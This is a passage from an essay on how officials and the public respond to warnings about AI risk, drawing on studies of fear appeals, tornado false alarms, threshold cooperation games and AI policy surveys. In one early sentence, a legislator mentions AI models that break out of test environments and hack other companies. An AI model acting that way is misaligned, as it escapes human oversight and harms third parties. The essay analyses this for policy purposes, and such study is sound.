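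Senator Adam Schiff is the clearest link between a developer's request and a legislator's position. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), published the day after Amodei's essay, he wrote that experts and industry executives were sending "a clear message". He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted the law to ensure that companies paced new developments properly. He introduced the MONITOR Act in December, but the bill relies on outside organisations for testing and does not directly limit the pace of progress. Schiff also wrote that he had been hearing about existential threats from AI for years.

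The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes Jacobs on models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. Her co-sponsor Don Beyer cited recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". The outline came 11 days before Amodei's November essay, so the essay cannot have prompted it. Earlier calls for pacing may have influenced the draft's limits on capability growth, but none of the sponsors' statements in the release mentions pacing or credits a developer with the idea.

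## How audiences respond to warnings: experiments and surveys

The sponsors of the 2026 bills cited both incidents and expert warnings, but their statements cannot show which of these changed anyone's mind. Experiments can separate these influences by giving similar people different messages and comparing their reactions. Most of the relevant experiments concern health or the climate, and most of the participants were students or members of the public, so the results are better evidence of how people in general react to a warning than of what a minister or an AI company's board will do.

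### Fear, and something to do about it

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat in order to persuade. A typical experiment gives one group a frightening message about smoking or dangerous driving and another group a milder one or none at all, then compares their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Across 248 comparisons, the frightening message moved people towards the recommended action by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This modest effect puts the average person who saw the frightening message ahead of about 61% of those who did not.

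The effect was about twice as large (0.43 against 0.21) when the message also told people that they could do what it recommended or that doing it would help. Messages without such a statement still had a small effect, so on average fear did not backfire. In 21 comparisons, people responded about equally to moderately and highly frightening messages, though the data are too sparse to rule out a modest difference.

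Messages that stressed both the severity of a threat and the audience's own exposure to it changed behaviour. When messages stressed only severity, the effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. People also responded more to requests for a single action, such as getting vaccinated, than to requests for repeated effort, such as regular exercise. These comparisons are between separate experiments, so other features of the messages may explain some of the differences in effect.

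Researchers still disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think these messages make people defensive and work only in rare cases. Changing what people do is harder than changing what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies it covers measured vaccination itself, and in that study the frightening message made no difference.

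A warning to officials or funders should name an action within their power. A frightened smoker can stop buying cigarettes, but an official who reads that AI may soon improve itself usually has no comparable option. For example, a funder could pay to train people who evaluate AI models, and a legislator could propose a rule requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does. Each is a single decision, which probably also helps. Jack Clark's lecture to finance officials named no such action.

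### Do stories of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

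The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this difference, and people in all of its groups thought present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

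This is good evidence that a person can worry about both catastrophic and immediate risks. It is weaker evidence about parliaments, where time spent on one bill is unavailable for another. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, while accepting that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. To test for such distraction, researchers would have to compare hearings, budgets and staff before and after a warning.

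### What false alarms do to later warnings

Tornadoes provide the best data on false alarms, because about three in four tornado warnings in the United States are not followed by a tornado. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings that turn out to be false). Other things being equal, a tornado was expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

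Forecasters can avoid false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they miss more storms and give shorter notice. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead time affected casualties about equally, so the National Weather Service could not save lives simply by trading one for the other. Simmons nevertheless told The Christian Science Monitor that he saw merit in reducing false alarms (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*).

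Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, dispute the idea that false alarms make people complacent. They surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and compared the answers with each county's record of tornado warnings. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether residents said they had taken protective action. Residents also had little idea what the ratio was, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

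Deaths are a more reliable measure than people's memories of what they did, but a comparison of regions can pick up differences that have nothing to do with false alarms. The surveys by Lim and colleagues were also unlikely to show the effect of a low false-alarm ratio, because the average in their participants' counties was about 87%. Of the other studies they review, one found that false alarms reduced trust in the National Weather Service, while another found that lowering the ratio made no significant difference to whether people followed winter weather warnings. False alarms probably do some harm, but people do not stop listening to warnings after a few of them.

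Audiences may be less forgiving of false alarms about AI, because no official has seen an intelligence explosion follow a warning, whereas residents of Alabama know that tornadoes sometimes do. White House advisers dismissed short timelines after a single disappointing product, GPT-5.

People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. In one survey that Lim and colleagues describe, some people regarded a tornado that changed direction as a near miss, while others judged a warning by whether their own property had been at risk. Similarly, if AI progress accelerated inside one company, a forecaster could consider their warning confirmed while a finance minister who saw no change in the economy considered the warning false. To avoid this disagreement, the warning has to state which event would confirm it.

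Even a correct warning can come too early. Tornado casualties fell as warning time increased to about 15 minutes, but with more notice than that, deaths were higher than with no warning at all. This may be because people concluded the alarm was false when nothing happened soon. A warning about AI may have to hold people's attention for years, so the speaker should set dates for confirming, revising or withdrawing it.

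### Danger points that nobody can locate

Warnings about AI often refer to a level of capability beyond which the danger rises sharply, though nobody knows where that level is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied how such uncertainty affects cooperation. They paid 400 German students to play a game in groups of ten, without telling them that it was designed with climate change in mind.

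Each player started with €31 and could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying, players announced a non-binding target for the group and a non-binding pledge of their own.

If everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and each player buys 15 chips, each spends €6, receives €7.50 and finishes with €32.50. If one player stops at the ten cheap chips while the others still buy 15, that player saves €5 but causes the loss and finishes with €22.25, so nobody gains by buying fewer.

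Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. To be safe, the group needs to buy 200, which would leave each player with €30. But a player who buys only the ten cheap chips while the others buy 20 each saves €10, gives up €0.50 in payments and adds ten percentage points to the risk of losing €15. That player finishes with €38 on average. Every player has the same incentive, and if all of them act on it, the loss is certain and each finishes with €20.

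The students behaved much as this reasoning suggests. When they knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. When they didn't know it, the loss was certain for 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely for the other four. All 20 suffered it. The groups with an unknown threshold had proposed higher targets, averaging about 166 chips, but bought fewer than 80. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which in some games could be anything from €10 to €20, made no significant difference.

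How much uncertainty is too much? Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated a dividing line. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range, one more expensive chip is worth buying when

loss ÷ width of range + €0.05 ≥ €1

With a loss of €15, this holds only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. They tested five ranges, each with ten groups of ten players.

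| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, where the theory predicted it would. The results in the first and last rows are identical to those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups rather than from a replication.

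In reality, scientists may narrow the range of possible thresholds as the danger approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, simulated this in a longer game with 240 participants in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone lost 90% of the money they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

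Groups that received no warning paid in $101 on average. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 raised the average only to $109, and the difference was not reliable. A more precise warning, which narrowed the range to $108–132, raised it to $124, slightly more than the $119 that groups paid when they knew the threshold. At a threshold of $120, 70% of groups with the precise warning would have succeeded, compared with 30% of groups with no warning, though with ten groups of each kind the gap could be due to chance. Two of the groups with the precise warning reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety, even though it would have cost each player only $22.

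AI developers are in a similar position to the players if each profits from advancing while all share the danger. Their uncertainty is also hard to remove, because researchers cannot yet agree whether *r* is above or below 1, let alone which level of capability would be catastrophic. More dialogue among developers may not be enough, since players with an uncertain threshold also made pledges and mostly broke them.

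However, the dividing line depends on the size of the loss. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the formula would put the line at a range of almost 160 chips, so even groups facing a threshold of 100–200 could in theory cooperate. A developer therefore has a reason to hold back despite great uncertainty if it believes that an uncontrolled AI would kill everyone, including its makers, but not if it expects a smaller disaster or expects others to suffer the harm. The players were also equally matched and had no way to punish each other, whereas a handful of AI companies can react to what their rivals do and governments can impose penalties.

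An uncertain danger threshold is still more useful than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which groups cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none.

### Does it help to say that change will be abrupt?

Formanski, Pein and colleagues (2022), in *Tipping points ahead?*, recruited 398 people online and divided them into four groups. One group received a short text and graph that showed global temperatures rising steadily. Another received a version in which temperatures rose faster after crossing tipping points, thresholds beyond which a small push can change the whole climate system. A third read a text that did not specify the path of warming, and the fourth read nothing.

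In one experiment, people who read about climate tipping points thought abrupt change was more likely than people who read about steady warming did. But they did not consider climate change riskier, more catastrophic or less controllable, and they felt no less able to act on it. People who read either forecast were willing to donate more to environmental organisations than people who read nothing. The experiment was designed to detect small-to-medium differences and could have missed smaller ones.

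This suggests that an audience can accept that AI progress may jump and still not become more concerned. An official who hears that two years of progress may arrive at once still needs to know what would go wrong, for example that a safeguard would be six months late. The experiment also gives some reassurance that talk of sudden change does not make an audience feel helpless.

Other evidence on helplessness is less comforting. *Public perceptions of climate tipping points* (Bellamy, 2023) reports a representative survey of 1,773 people in Britain, in which 29% expected humanity to respond effectively to climate change in general, but only 20% expected an effective response to tipping points. A quarter had never heard of any of the ten tipping points listed. Despite this pessimism, a majority supported each of six possible responses, from energy efficiency (83%) to reflecting sunlight away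 from the Earth (56%). The survey did not test different messages, so it cannot show whether hearing about tipping points made anyone more pessimistic.

### What officials and the public think about AI

Officials' opinions can change quickly when a technology becomes visible. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%.

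ChatGPT is a plausible cause, but the news coverage and expert warnings that followed it may also have contributed, and a survey cannot separate their effects. The pattern fits the weight members of Congress gave to incidents in 2026.

In the same surveys, 52% of the officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Most thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years. A briefing for officials like these should therefore begin with what their own office may have to decide. However, local officials do not control frontier AI, and the survey answers are more than three years old.

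*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants compared pairs of hypothetical regulations that differed in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. They preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, and the preference was stronger among those who saw AI's effects on society as unpredictable.

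The researchers did not vary how unpredictable AI seemed, so this result does not show that emphasising uncertainty would make people more cautious. People who already favour caution may be more inclined to call AI unpredictable. Elite respondents (those with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs) favoured safety less strongly than others. Officials and funders tend to come from this group, so a message that works on the general public may have less effect on them.

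People in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. This matters for any proposed international slowdown, which would depend most on agreement from China and the United States.

### Personalised futures and the risk of manipulation

A risk that nobody has experienced can seem remote even to people who understand it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this with an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. Participants answer questions, read an opening based on their answers, and continue the story for about six or seven minutes while the system suggests phrases.

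In one experiment with 1,007 Americans, those who used the system wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In another with 894 participants, they wrote about an ordinary day disrupted by a cyberattack on satellites. One comparison group read an expert's story about the issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects of the personalised story in standard deviations.

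| Outcome | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding feels personally relevant | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Support for science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attacks feel personally relevant | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer, but support for policy rose substantially only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect this is because most people already had opinions about science funding. If so, a personalised story about AI would probably have had more effect in 2022 than now. The experiments measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the effects may not last.

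Detail made the stories vivid but gave people something to reject. The 14-month wait was among the most common reasons people gave both for the story working and for its failing. One participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. *AI 2027* runs the same risk by naming months and numbering models, since a reader who rejects one detail may dismiss the whole forecast.

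The method could also make an invented danger feel as close as a real one. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that participants knew the general topic in advance and could reject any suggestion. But whoever runs the system chooses the scenario and how strongly to steer it, and could decide not to disclose the topic. An AI company might use such a tool to help a senator imagine a rival country winning the race to superintelligence. The senator's alarm would not be evidence that the scenario was likely. A responsible operator would tell participants who wrote the scenario and how probable it is before the exercise began, and would let a critic choose the alternative they imagine next.

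### Choosing the words

None of these studies compared the same warning with and without a number, so the case for giving probabilities rests mainly on how people use forecasts. According to research cited by Lim and colleagues, a forecaster who gives a yes-or-no warning has to guess how many false alarms the audience will tolerate. Suppose one agency should prepare if the chance of a loss is above 5%, and another, whose safeguards cost more, only if it is above 20%. If the chance is 10%, telling both to prepare would mislead the second agency and giving no warning would mislead the first, but stating the probability lets each decide correctly.

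Because probabilities are easy to misunderstand, Barrett and Dannenberg let their players watch a spinning wheel set the threshold. In a briefing, "one chance in ten" beside a simple picture may work better than a bare percentage. The number also belongs in the sentence a journalist is most likely to quote, since headlines about Christiano's forecasts left it out.

Choosing between one scenario and several is harder. A single story can make an unfamiliar risk feel real, but it may suggest more certainty than the speaker has. Presenting several is more honest about the uncertainty, but results from the threshold games suggest that people cooperate less when the range of possible danger points is wide. Giving a narrower range than the evidence supports in order to encourage cooperation would be manipulation, and it would also make a false alarm more likely.

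A better solution is to ask for something worth doing in every scenario, such as a reporting rule. The speaker can describe one scenario in detail to explain the danger, mention the others briefly, and make the same request for all of them.

When an action is too burdensome to take now, a warning can propose a trigger for taking it later. For example, a warning might read: "We think there is about a one-in-five chance that AI progress will triple in speed before 2029. We ask the agency to write its emergency rules by next June and to apply them if AI completes a month-long research project without help. We will review this forecast every six months." Officials would know what to do and when, and could later check whether the forecast was right. Agreeing on the trigger early also eases the evidence dilemma.

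A trigger also gives rivals a definite point to coordinate on. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an extra target halfway through the game modestly improved groups' chances of reaching the final one. But the known threshold was so effective because a group that fell short of 150 chips automatically lost its money, whereas a company that ignores an agreed trigger may lose nothing. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding a penalty, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. For AI, a government could block the release of any model whose developer continued past the trigger.
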